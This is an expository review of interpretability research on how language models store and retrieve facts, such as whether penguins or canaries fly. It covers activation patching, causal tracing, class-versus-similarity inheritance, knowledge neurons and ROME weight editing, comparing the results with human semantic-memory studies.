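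Agarwal also put the two kinds of information in conflict by copying a vector from "language of Japan" into "capital of France". Copying in the middle layers usually produced "French", which combines the copied relation with the original subject. Copying in late layers usually produced "Japanese", the complete answer to the prompt the vector came from.

In the experiment most relevant to localization, Agarwal patched either the subject's token or the final token across 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. In early and middle layers, patching the subject's token produced the other subject's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in about 2.4%, or two of the 83 pairs. In late layers, patching the final token did so in 88% to 97% of cases and patching the subject's token in only 2% to 4%. The switch came at or just after the layer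 where the table shows the subject beginning to transfer.

The position that the answer depends on therefore changes with the layer, so no single location is right for the whole model. For the eagle, a patching experiment at layer 10 might point to the animal's name, and the same experiment at layer 28 might point to the answer position. Both results would be correct for their layer. A late patch at "eagle" could fail to change the answer even if the vector there still held the information about flight, because that information may already have been copied to the answer position.

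Agarwal describes the late arrival of the subject as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The experiment supports the claim about routing better than the claim about knowledge. An early patch at the subject's token could succeed even if the vector only identified Japan and later layers supplied Tokyo. The results show when the answer starts to depend on a different position, but not when the model retrieves the fact.

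### Several sets of layers for one fact

Hochman and colleagues first tested how early a model could stop processing at the subject's position, using 2,000 prompts each on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They froze the subject's vectors by copying them from one layer into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

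Agarwal found that the subject takes effect at the answer position around layer 20 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the two models behave alike, the subject's vector is sufficient for about 15 layers before its information has finished moving to the answer position. Here too, the vector might only identify Angela Merkel, and later heads might supply "German" from their own weights.

Next, Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vectors had to pass through. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vectors through only a few layers. At every skipped layer before the end of the path, they inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need information about Merkel at the skipped layers.

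| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, counting the input vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, which agrees with the athlete study. The claim that the layers are non-contiguous holds mainly for Qwen. Two thirds of Llama's paths skipped no layers, and the average was 0.7.

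Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative paths by continuing the search into deeper layers, so that the model had to retrieve the fact later than usual. The model often succeeded, and in about a third of cases it did so even when they joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other. Retrieval is therefore redundant, as in the earlier two-copy example.

The search can miss paths, so the true redundancy may be higher, but Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. The layer where these paths end also depends on the method. When the researchers inserted an earlier vector for Merkel at the skipped layers instead of one for Gates, the paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three later in Qwen.

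Much of the three-step account still holds. Processing at the subject's position usually finishes early, and the model needs the result. When Hochman and colleagues overwrote it with another person's vector after the end of the main path, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. Their experiments do not show whether MLP layers are the main source of the attributes, because they patched whole layers and did not separate attention from MLP outputs. They also did not test how the relation reaches the answer position.

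The idea of a clean handover is less well supported, because later tokens often need to read the subject while the model is still processing it. Hochman and colleagues supplied the subject's completed vector to the later layers and left another person's vectors in all the earlier ones. The completed vector should have been enough if the model finished it before reading it, but Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. About 15% of all paths needed to read the subject as early as the first layer, which the researchers had not expected.

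### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

All the studies so far selected prompts that the model answered correctly or nearly so. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. They examined the 1,209 prompts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. CounterFact is a collection of statements by Meng and colleagues that Geva and colleagues also used. They judged that 510 prompts probably allowed a shortcut and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

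They therefore built four separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, they used well-known subjects and kept correct answers that stayed the same across different wordings and showed no sign of a shortcut. For shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have stored anything, and kept answers that stayed the same, such as South Korea for someone with a Korean-sounding name. For guesses, they kept answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that changed with the wording. The fourth set contained ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact.

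They then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout on each set. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, with approximate peak drops in the probability of the model's prediction:

| Set | Drop after blocking the subject | Drop after blocking other words | Where causal tracing finds the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% | Middle MLP layers at the last subject position |
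| Guesses | 40% | 50% | Late layers at the answer position |
| Shortcuts | Little or none | 20% | No position stands out |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% | Late layers at the answer position |

Only exact recall produced the peak that Meng and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of stored facts. This supports their interpretation, because the peak was strongest where the model most probably used a stored fact and absent for ordinary text. Based on the knockout results, Saynova and colleagues suggest that the drops of up to 60% and 45% reported by Geva and colleagues seem to average over recall and guesswork. In pure recall, the subject matters more and the other words matter less.

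Next, they combined the three sets of factual prompts in roughly equal parts. The average again had a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets that lacked one. A large effect in a third of the prompts can be enough to produce such a peak. If those prompts have an effect of 0.60 at that site and the rest have 0.05, the average is about 0.23. The site would stand out if the effect were 0.05 everywhere else, and a reader might suppose that most of the prompts rely on it.

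The sets are imperfect. The shortcut set mixes answers that come from the form of a name with answers that come from the wording, such as "London" after "was born in" regardless of the person. Blocking the subject should affect only the first kind, so the row for shortcuts combines results that should differ. Invented people are also unfamiliar to the model, which might change its processing for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL express only 191 different facts.

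Still, the differences are large enough to help identify which set an individual prompt belongs to. Saynova and colleagues trained a small network to do this from a prompt's causal tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The same sorting would help with animals, but the test for guesses would need changing. It currently counts an answer as stable if the answer is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. For a yes/no question, both "yes" and "no" would usually pass, so the test should require the same first choice each time. Invented animals would work much as invented people do. If a model consistently answers that a "marsh velkhawk" can fly, it must be relying on something other than a stored fact about that animal, most likely the "hawk" in its name.

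## Whether flight is stored with the species or with the class

A model that can generalise to invented animals could be doing the same for familiar ones. If its weights encode that birds fly and that a canary is a bird, it doesn't need a separate record that canaries fly.

### Three hypotheses

On the species hypothesis, the model stores separately whether each animal can fly. On the class hypothesis, it stores "can fly" once, for birds, and every bird inherits the property unless the model also stores an exception for it, as with the penguin. On the similarity hypothesis, the model works out the answer from how closely an animal resembles others that do or don't fly, without storing the property for either the species or the class.

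| | Species | Class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Has its own record: flies | Is a bird, and birds fly | Resembles robins and sparrows, so it flies |
| Penguin | Has its own record: doesn't fly | Has an exception that overrides the rule for birds | Resembles ducks as well as ostriches, so the answer is uncertain |
| Bat | Has its own record: flies | Has an exception that overrides the rule for mammals | Resembles mice as well as birds, so the answer is uncertain |

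The simplest version of the similarity hypothesis is a weighted vote among known animals:

estimate = (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here s is the similarity to a known animal, and f is 1 if that animal flies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the known animals are the robin, the duck, the ostrich and the mouse. With invented similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the canary scores 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. The penguin (0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.60, which wrongly favors flight, and the bat (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7) scores 0.50, which favors neither answer. A similarity measure that gave more weight to wing size relative to body weight might get all three right, so the hypothesis is hard to refute until someone specifies the measure.

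Accuracy alone can't separate the hypotheses, since even the rule "birds fly" gives the right answer for 88% of the invented list. Intervening on the model could help distinguish them. If the model stores flight with the class, deleting that one record should make it fail on canaries, robins and sparrows together, but it should still answer correctly about penguins. If it stores flight with each species, deleting one record should make it fail only on that species.

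### How long people take to answer

Psychologists asked the same question about human memory long before language models existed. Collins and Quillian (1969), in *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory*, timed people as they judged short sentences true or false. They proposed that memory is a network in which "canary" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "animal". Each property is stored at the highest level where it applies, so singing is stored with the canary, flying with birds and skin with animals. This saves space, because "has skin" needs only one entry for all animals, but retrieval takes longer when a person has to follow links to reach the property.

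The times fitted this account. People took about 1.31 seconds to confirm sentences like "a canary can sing", 1.38 seconds for "a canary can fly" and 1.47 seconds for "a canary has skin". Each extra link seemed to add roughly 0.08 seconds. On this reading, people store flight with birds and infer it for canaries.

Other researchers soon found effects that the network did not predict. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is one, although both are one link away from "bird". They also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although "animal" should be further away in the network. Typicality, or how good an example of the class something is, predicted response times better than the number of links did.

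Feature comparison, a rival account from the 1970s, explains typicality directly. Each concept has its own list of features, and a person decides whether a chicken is a bird by checking how well the two lists match. The hierarchy is only implicit in the overlap between the lists.

The difference in times could also reflect practice with the pairs of words, since people often hear that canaries sing but almost never that they have skin. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, give the example of someone who knows a lot about killer whales. That person might well have memorised that killer whales breathe air, but nobody memorises this about robins. The same person could look up the fact about whales and infer the one about robins, so the species hypothesis would be true of whales and the class hypothesis true of robins.

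To remove these influences, Murphy and colleagues taught people new categories in four experiments. In one, the hierarchy was implicit in a set of coloured shapes, and people judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". In another, they learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in a third they studied a tree of new categories explicitly. The pattern that Collins and Quillian had found appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find this difficult and avoid it when possible.

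Their experiments tested relations between categories, such as whether all pink things are empty, using material that participants had only recently learned. People might organise knowledge they have used since childhood differently. Still, if people rarely build an efficient hierarchy even under ideal conditions, the time they take to judge sentences about canaries is weak evidence that they have built one for birds.

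Murphy and colleagues also describe a case that favours inference from the class. If a friend says she has a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, people at once assume that it has four legs and probably barks. They have no features stored under "muffelet", and feature comparison needs some to start from, so they seem to take these features from "dog".

### A network with no separate place for each fact

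In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist David Rumelhart built a small neural network that learned the facts in Quillian's hierarchy without containing one. Rogers and McClelland (2000), in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, extended it to 21 plants and animals, including the canary, the robin, the sparrow and the penguin. Each input consists of an item and one of four kinds of question: what the item is called, what it looks like, what it can do or what parts it has. For "canary" and "can", the correct output is "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

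Leaving out constant terms, the network computes its answer in three steps:

r = f(W₁ · item)

h = f(W₂ · r + W₃ · question)

output = f(W₄ · h)

Each W is a table of weights, and f maps every number into a fixed range. The vector r represents the item and is the same for every question, while h also depends on the question. Training starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error.

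The question "where is the fact that canaries fly?" has no good answer here, because no set of weights stores that fact alone. The canary's weights in W₁ are used for every fact about canaries, so deleting them also removes the facts that canaries sing and have feathers. The weights in W₄ that lead to "fly" are used for every animal, so deleting them also removes the fact that robins fly.

The network can nevertheless behave as if it had a rule for birds. Rumelhart had trained his original version on the robin and the canary. He then added a sparrow and trained the network only on the facts that it was a bird, an animal and a living thing, changing only the new item's own weights. When he queried the network for what a sparrow can do, the output included flying. The training had given the sparrow a vector similar to those of the robin and the canary, and similar vectors lead to similar outputs.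 This weakens the argument from the muffelet, because a class name can be the feature that the comparison starts from.

Exceptions take longer to learn. In Rogers and McClelland's training data, most plants had leaves but the pine did not. After 150 corrections, the network still strongly activated "leaves" for the pine. The error disappeared only when the pine's vector had moved far enough from those of other plants. Rogers and McClelland illustrate the effect with the pine, but the penguin's similarity to flying birds should cause the same kind of error. The final network had learned the exception, so a system based on similarity can still get penguins right.

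Similarity in this network also depends on the question. When Rogers and McClelland asked what things can do, the vectors for all the plants were nearly identical, because the only thing any plant in the data can do is grow. When they asked what things look like, the plants' vectors differed more. They then taught the network an invented property of one item and tested which other items it applied the property to. Early in training, the network applied it to every item in the same broad category. Later, it applied it to different groups depending on whether the property concerned appearance, behaviour or parts. So an animal's nearest neighbours for flight need not be its nearest neighbours for colour, which partly answers the objection that similarity is too crude to predict flight.

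Semantic dementia provides some further evidence. People with this brain disease gradually lose their knowledge of concepts, usually starting with the details. Shown a picture of an eagle, one patient called it a duck in September 1991, a bird in March 1992 and a horse in March 1993. Another patient, drawing a swan from memory, gave it four legs. Quillian's hierarchy does not easily explain this order of loss, because it ties specific properties most closely to each concept. When researchers added random noise to the item vectors of a Rumelhart network, the network also lost the canary's singing before its movement, and it began to attribute leaves to the pine again. A language model organised like this network should, when damaged, start to claim that penguins fly before it denies that canaries do.

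Rogers and McClelland's network is only partly comparable to a language model, because they coded each fact by hand and its items had no names to read and no surrounding text. But it resembles the route from subject to answer in a transformer, where early layers enrich the subject's vector and the question then determines which attribute matters. A transformer's weights are also used for many facts at once, so it could have learned that canaries fly without storing that fact separately.

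### Invented properties in language models

A direct test of inheritance in language models has to avoid facts the models learned in training. For this reason, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used made-up properties in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. Their prompts stated that a category, such as birds, was "daxable" and asked whether something else, such as robins, was daxable too. Since no training text describes daxable animals, a model can answer only from the relation between the two nouns.

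Rodriguez and colleagues built 2,016 pairs in which the second noun belonged to the category and an equal number in which it didn't. Half of the non-members were the things most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. They measured similarity in two ways. SPoSE was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and word-sense similarity was based on the contexts in which another language model had processed each word.

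On the SPoSE measure, similarity to "bird" was 0.95 for the eagle, 0.92 for the bee and 0.82 for the penguin. If birds are daxable, strict class inheritance predicts that penguins are daxable and bees are not, whereas the similarity hypothesis predicts that bees are more likely to be daxable than penguins. For flight, similarity would give the better answer, since bees fly and penguins don't.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested four models with between two and nine billion weights. For each pair they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

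P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model's answer counted as correct if this share was above 0.5 for members of the category and below 0.5 for non-members. The models were right 79% to 90% of the time. When the question was about a different invented property from the one in the premise, they correctly preferred "no" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just answering "yes" to related nouns.

The models' preference for "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE similarity and 0.26 to 0.42 for word-sense similarity. These figures partly reflect class membership, because members tend to be more similar to their category than the non-members are, half of which were chosen for being dissimilar. When the pairs were split by membership and by high or low similarity, the models on average preferred "yes" for members even when similarity was low, and more strongly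 when it was high. High similarity also raised the preference for "yes" among non-members, though seldom above 0.5. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which averaged above 0.5 for non-members that people judged similar.

Membership seems to decide most answers, and similarity affects how firm they are. People show at least part of this pattern. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, they were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Rodriguez and colleagues note that he did not test non-members such as bats, so nobody knows whether people's answers depend on membership in the same way.

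Graded answers of this kind may be reasonable, because "birds are daxable" could be a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds can fly". Someone who had learned that penguins and ostriches are often exceptions would have good reason to be less sure that penguins are daxable.

### Do class and similarity have separate directions?

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that encodes the judgment "B is a kind of A". They used a version of distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions in the activations to patch. If patching those directions from a prompt about birds and robins into a prompt about birds and orchids changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", the directions encode the judgment. The score is the share of patches after which the model gives the intended answer.

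Patches at the premise noun did poorly. The best results came around the last token of the noun in the question, near layer 10 in Mistral 7B and between layers 10 and 20 in Gemma-2 9B. This is the first position where the model has read both nouns in full and can compare them. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the method to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of yes and no. The scores were always lower, which suggests that the method wasn't simply forcing whatever answer it was trained to produce.

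To test whether the directions tracked class membership or similarity, they first trained them only on pairs in which members were similar to their category and non-members weren't. A direction that tracked either one would succeed on these pairs. They then tested the directions on members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity, and the scores fell substantially in every model.

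In a harder test, they trained the directions on all kinds of pairs, so that only class membership predicted the right answer throughout. The table gives the results for SPoSE similarity:

| Model | Correct answers without patching | Patching score, all kinds of pairs | Patching score, conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
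| Llama-3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Even directions trained to track membership did much worse when similarity conflicted with it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models' representations.

The drop is reliable, but the experiment doesn't justify the word "fundamentally". With word-sense similarity, the scores fell by only three to five points, compared with 17 or 18 in the table. The patching scores on all pairs are also close to the models' ordinary accuracy. If the intact models make most of their errors on conflicting pairs, as the effect of similarity on their answers suggests, a patch could transfer exactly what the model computes and still score badly on those pairs. A model could also compute membership and similarity separately, then add them a few layers later. Training directions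 on conflicting pairs alone would be a better test of whether membership and similarity can be separated.

Using an invented property helps in studying inheritance but limits what the results show about flight. These models can pass a property from a class to its members when the prompt states that the class has it. They may not do this for canaries and flight, because their training text may have mentioned canaries flying so often that no inference is necessary.

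### Looking for classes in the layers

If models organise facts by class, facts about related animals might depend on similar layers. Burger, Hu and Le (2024) tested this in *Beyond Individual Facts*, using causal tracing on three sizes of GPT-2. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 120,000 short factual statements about 34 concepts. Some followed biological classification from the American crow or the dog, through genus and family, up to all organisms with complex cells. For comparison, they included part-whole relations, such as the organ systems of the human body and the systems of a car.

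GPT-2 XL completed only 20% to 23% of the statements correctly, and Burger and colleagues traced only those. They recorded the layer at which restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject position had the largest average effect:

| Group in the bird series | Peak layer | Group in the dog series | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crow | 5 | Domestic dog | 16 |
| Crow genus | 4 | Dog genus | 5 |
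| Crow family | 16 | Dog-like carnivores | 15 |
| Perching birds | 5 | Carnivores | 15 |
| Birds | 15 | Mammals | 15 |
| Vertebrates and close relatives | 15 | Vertebrates and close relatives | 5 |

General facts of the kind used in earlier work peaked at layer 17, while most of the body and car systems peaked at or near layer 5. Burger and colleagues report that related categories rely on similar regions, and that this is clearer for animals than for parts and wholes. They did not find a specific region for each group.

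As the bird groups become broader, the peak moves from layer 5 to 4 to 16 and back to 5, which doesn't look like a hierarchy laid out across the layers. The peak seems to alternate between an area near layer 5 and another near layer 15. If both areas have similar effects, small differences in the statements could determine which one contains the peak.

The groups also don't match the levels needed to test the class hypothesis. Burger and colleagues kept the groups from overlapping by excluding the members of each group from the broader groups above it, so the "birds" group leaves out crows and other perching birds. The experiment compares crows with other birds, rather than facts about one species with a general rule about birds. Even finding a single location for the whole "birds" group wouldn't show that crows inherit flight from it.

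In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) compared broader and narrower concepts directly in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They took nouns for animals, foods and trees from WordNet, a large database of word meanings, and had the language model Grok-3 arrange them into hierarchies. They then patched each noun's vector into a question about another noun and measured how much the logit of the patched-in noun's answer rose. For example, patching "turmeric" over "cherry" in a question about colour should raise the logit for "yellow".

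They repeated this at every layer and summarised the results in one number per noun:

centre = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w₅ℓ₅

The ℓ's are the five layers with the largest effects. The weights w add up to one and are greater for layers with larger effects. A concept's centre is the average of its nouns' centres. Almeida and colleagues interpret a lower centre to mean that the information is stored in earlier layers.

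In most combinations of model and category, the narrower concept had the lower centre in 61% to 78% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. The results for animals were weaker:

| Model | Narrower animal concept comes first (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 66.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 50.4 |

For trees, Llama-2 showed the opposite order, and the narrower concept came first in only 22% of comparisons. Almeida and colleagues suggest that this category has a flatter hierarchy. Patching individual attention heads produced no consistent order, which they take as a sign that concepts are spread across heads.

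An order from narrow to broad would fit a model that first recognises a canary and then classes it as a bird. But the centre is calculated from patching results, so it may not be where the weights supply the concept. In the turmeric example, the prompt that supplied the vector described turmeric as a yellow spice, so the patch could have carried the colour from that description.

Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that one person checked the dataset and that word frequency may explain some of the exceptions. Two of the six models were at or near chance on animals, so the study gives little reason to expect that a model has a stage where it retrieves facts about birds in general.

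### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

All three hypotheses assume that "eagle" and "can fly" are separate items that a model has to connect, but interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which the two are not separate.

Imagine a model that recognises a thousand animals and represents them in a space of only fifty dimensions. The dimensions correspond to fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and length of tail. Each animal is a direction in this space, and its coordinates are its attributes:

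eagle = c₁ · size + c₂ · furriness + … + c₅₀ · flight

If the attribute directions are perpendicular and the animal vector has length one, a typical coordinate is about 1/√50, or 0.14, in size. A thousand directions can fit into fifty dimensions because most pairs overlap only slightly and few animals appear at the same time.

Different parts of the model can read this one vector in different ways. One part might respond to the eagle direction and supply a fact about eagles, such as what they hunt. Another might respond to flight in any animal. The size direction might also be used for houses and economies. The thousand animals and the fifty attributes would then all be real features, in the sense that some part of the model uses them.

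No single list of features makes all these parts look simple. If a researcher describes activations by animal, the part that reads the eagle direction has one clear input, but the part that reads flight has small inputs from all thousand animals. If the researcher describes activations by attribute, the flight part has one input, and the eagle part has fifty. Using both lists at once doesn't help, because each already accounts for the whole vector, so adding them produces a vector twice as long as the real one. Halving every feature fixes the length, but then no feature has the value that the model's parts read.

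Suppose a model represents each animal with fifty coordinates, and the one for flight is +0.14 for the eagle and −0.14 for the penguin. A researcher replaces the eagle's flight coordinate with the penguin's and leaves the other 49 alone. The part of the model that detects eagles multiplies matching coordinates and adds them up, so it now gets 49/50 − 1/50, or 0.96 of its usual value. The model still recognises an eagle, but its answer about flight may change. This doesn't show that the model stores the eagle and its ability to fly in separate places, because the flight coordinate is part of the eagle's representation.

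In such a model, the eagle's vector has its own coordinate along a flight direction shared by all animals, and animals with nearby vectors have similar coordinates. Flight therefore isn't stored exclusively with the species or the class. A broader direction that combines wings, feathers and a beak could represent "bird", and another part of the model could read it to supply facts about birds.

Critics replied that the attributes are then the only basic units, and that "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. They argued that a model with a real concept of an elephant should be able to represent a tiny, furry, pink one and still distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes, which would require a label for each animal separate from its attributes. Defenders answered that the model can add a few attributes to the elephant vector and the parts that detect elephants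 will still respond, although it can't set every attribute freely. A "cute rabbit" would also be represented as slightly cuter than "cute" alone, because the rabbit vector already contains some cuteness, but this seemed harmless to them.

Another objection is that a model can learn new attributes. Suppose further training teaches it which animal names score well in Scrabble, adding a fifty-first attribute. Older parts of the model would still use the original fifty, while newer parts would use all fifty-one. A researcher might call both inputs "elephant" although they differ. A separate label for elephant would give the old and new parts a shared input. The reply was that an animal's direction can shift during training in any model, and that a good method of analysis should detect the difference instead of giving both directions the same name.

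The defenders also proposed a compromise, a hundred-dimensional space in which fifty dimensions encode attributes and fifty are random. The random dimensions could identify each animal, as a label would. The defenders expected the same difficulty to remain because some parts of the model would still read the attributes while others would read the whole animal, but they had not fully worked this out.

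Nobody in this debate measured a real model, and the example assumes exact, perpendicular attributes that a trained network may not have. Rodriguez and colleagues found the entanglement one would expect if classes and similarities shared directions, but a model with separate labels could produce it too. An eagle that can no longer use its wings would be a useful test case. If the activations keep a separate label for the eagle, the parts of the model that supply its diet and plumage should respond exactly as before. If they don't, the response should weaken slightly whenever the eagle in the text loses one of its usual attributes.

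## Finding the fact in the weights, and changing it

Probing and patching leave the weights unchanged, so after the experiment the model still answers that penguins can't fly. To change the answer for every later prompt, a researcher has to change the weights. Doing so could also test more directly where the model stores the fact. If the model stored it in a few weights, changing them should change its answer about penguins flying and little else.

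### Knowledge neurons

If an MLP layer works like a lookup table, a single fact might depend on only a few of its neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in a 12-layer version of BERT. They gave the model sentences with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron as follows:

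score = ā · ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(αā) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is scaled to a fraction α of normal, and P′ is the slope of P. If nothing else changes, the score equals P(ā) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.30 normally and 0.24 with the neuron off, its score is 0.06.

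A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings per fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

On average, two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some drop was expected, since the score selects neurons for their effect on this probability. In a more independent test on web text, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 when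 it mentioned just the subject.

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the vector that each of the fact's neurons adds, then added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded.

Dai and colleagues found most of the neurons in the top layers, while causal tracing highlights the middle layers. The two results may describe different stages of the same recall, because Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where the model predicts the answer, and causal tracing also finds late layers important there.

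### The same search finds grammar

Critics of the idea later applied the same search to grammar. In "Carl cures ___ horses", the model has to rank "those" above "that", just as it has to rank "Ottawa" above "Vienna" for the capital of Canada. Across 1,000 pairs of such sentences, the search found one neuron in every case that required "these" or "those", and another in 93% of the cases that required "this" and 75% of the cases that required "that". These neurons were in the top layers, like the ones for facts, and the search localized grammar about as sharply as facts.

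Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less probable and most singular ones more probable. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often appears with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect both a grammatical rule and which words occur together. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so a large relative change in probability can leave nearly every answer unchanged.

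The critics concluded that MLP weights store complex patterns, some of which have a clear grammatical or semantic interpretation, but that these patterns do not constitute "knowledge". The grammar result alone doesn't establish the second claim, because a model could store grammar and facts in the same kind of component. The result does show that finding a few neurons for "eagles fly" would not identify a special mechanism for facts.

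Their stronger argument is that edits often fail to carry over to synonyms and to the reverse statement, which they proposed as requirements for a change in knowledge. If the model now completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". They tested this on the more precise editing method that Meng and colleagues developed. It changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases. The change carried over to synonyms in 52% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Llama 2, and to the reverse statement in only about a quarter of cases in GPT-2 XL and a third in Llama 2.

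Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work in one direction. They regard "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. On that view, the failed reversals reflect how the model stores facts, and the edit may have changed exactly what it was meant to. That explanation doesn't extend to synonyms. If an edited model generated the statement that penguins can fly but also the statement that they can't take to the air, it would be hard to argue that it had a new belief about penguins.

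### Writing "penguins can fly" into one layer

Meng and colleagues call their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats a whole MLP layer as the memory, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for a few MLP neurons. When the model processes "penguins", the layer's neurons produce a list of activations, a. A matrix W, whose columns are the vectors the neurons contribute, converts this list into the layer's output, W·a. The edit changes W so that the output for penguins becomes a different vector, m*, while the outputs for everything else change as little as possible.

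There are three steps:

1. Find a. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end with "penguins", and average the activations at the last subject position.
2. Find m*. Search for the output vector that, when inserted at that position, makes the model answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Penguins are a", so that it still treats penguins as penguins.
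3. Change the matrix:

W_new = W + (m* − W·a)(C⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises the activation lists that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by a gives exactly m*, as required. The added part is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row. It can still change nearly every number in W, so the new fact isn't stored in any particular neuron.

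The formula also determines how much the edit affects other animals. For an animal with activations b, the layer's output changes by

(m* − W·a) × (aᵀC⁻¹b) / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

The fraction on the right is 1 for penguins. Suppose that C has no effect and all activation lists have length one. If the ostrich's list overlaps with the penguin's by 0.3, the ostrich receives 30% of the change, and an eagle with no overlap receives none. "Emperor penguins" ends in the same word as "penguins", so it would probably receive most of the change. That would be good if the edit is meant to cover all penguins, but not if it is meant for one species.

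Yes/no questions create a problem in the second step. The search accepts any m* that produces a "yes", including one that makes the model answer "yes" to any question about penguins. The penalty might not prevent this, because it only concerns how the model describes penguins. A researcher would have to check that the edited model still answers "no" to "Can penguins breathe underwater?".

Meng and colleagues tested their method on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact. After each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it did so for paraphrases, and whether it still preferred the old answer for neighbouring subjects, for which that answer is true. In the penguin example, the ostrich would be a neighbour. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

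| Method | New answer preferred | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with limits on how far weights can move | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. Editing knowledge neurons did barely better than leaving the model unedited, but Dai and colleagues designed that method for BERT, a different kind of model.

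Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at other layers and token positions. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and its success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, and they took this as confirmation that these MLP layers store facts.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

That match is between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues) tests whether it also holds for individual facts. If restoring layer 6 has the largest effect for one fact and restoring layer 15 for another, a researcher might expect the first fact to be easiest to change at layer 6 and the second at layer 15.

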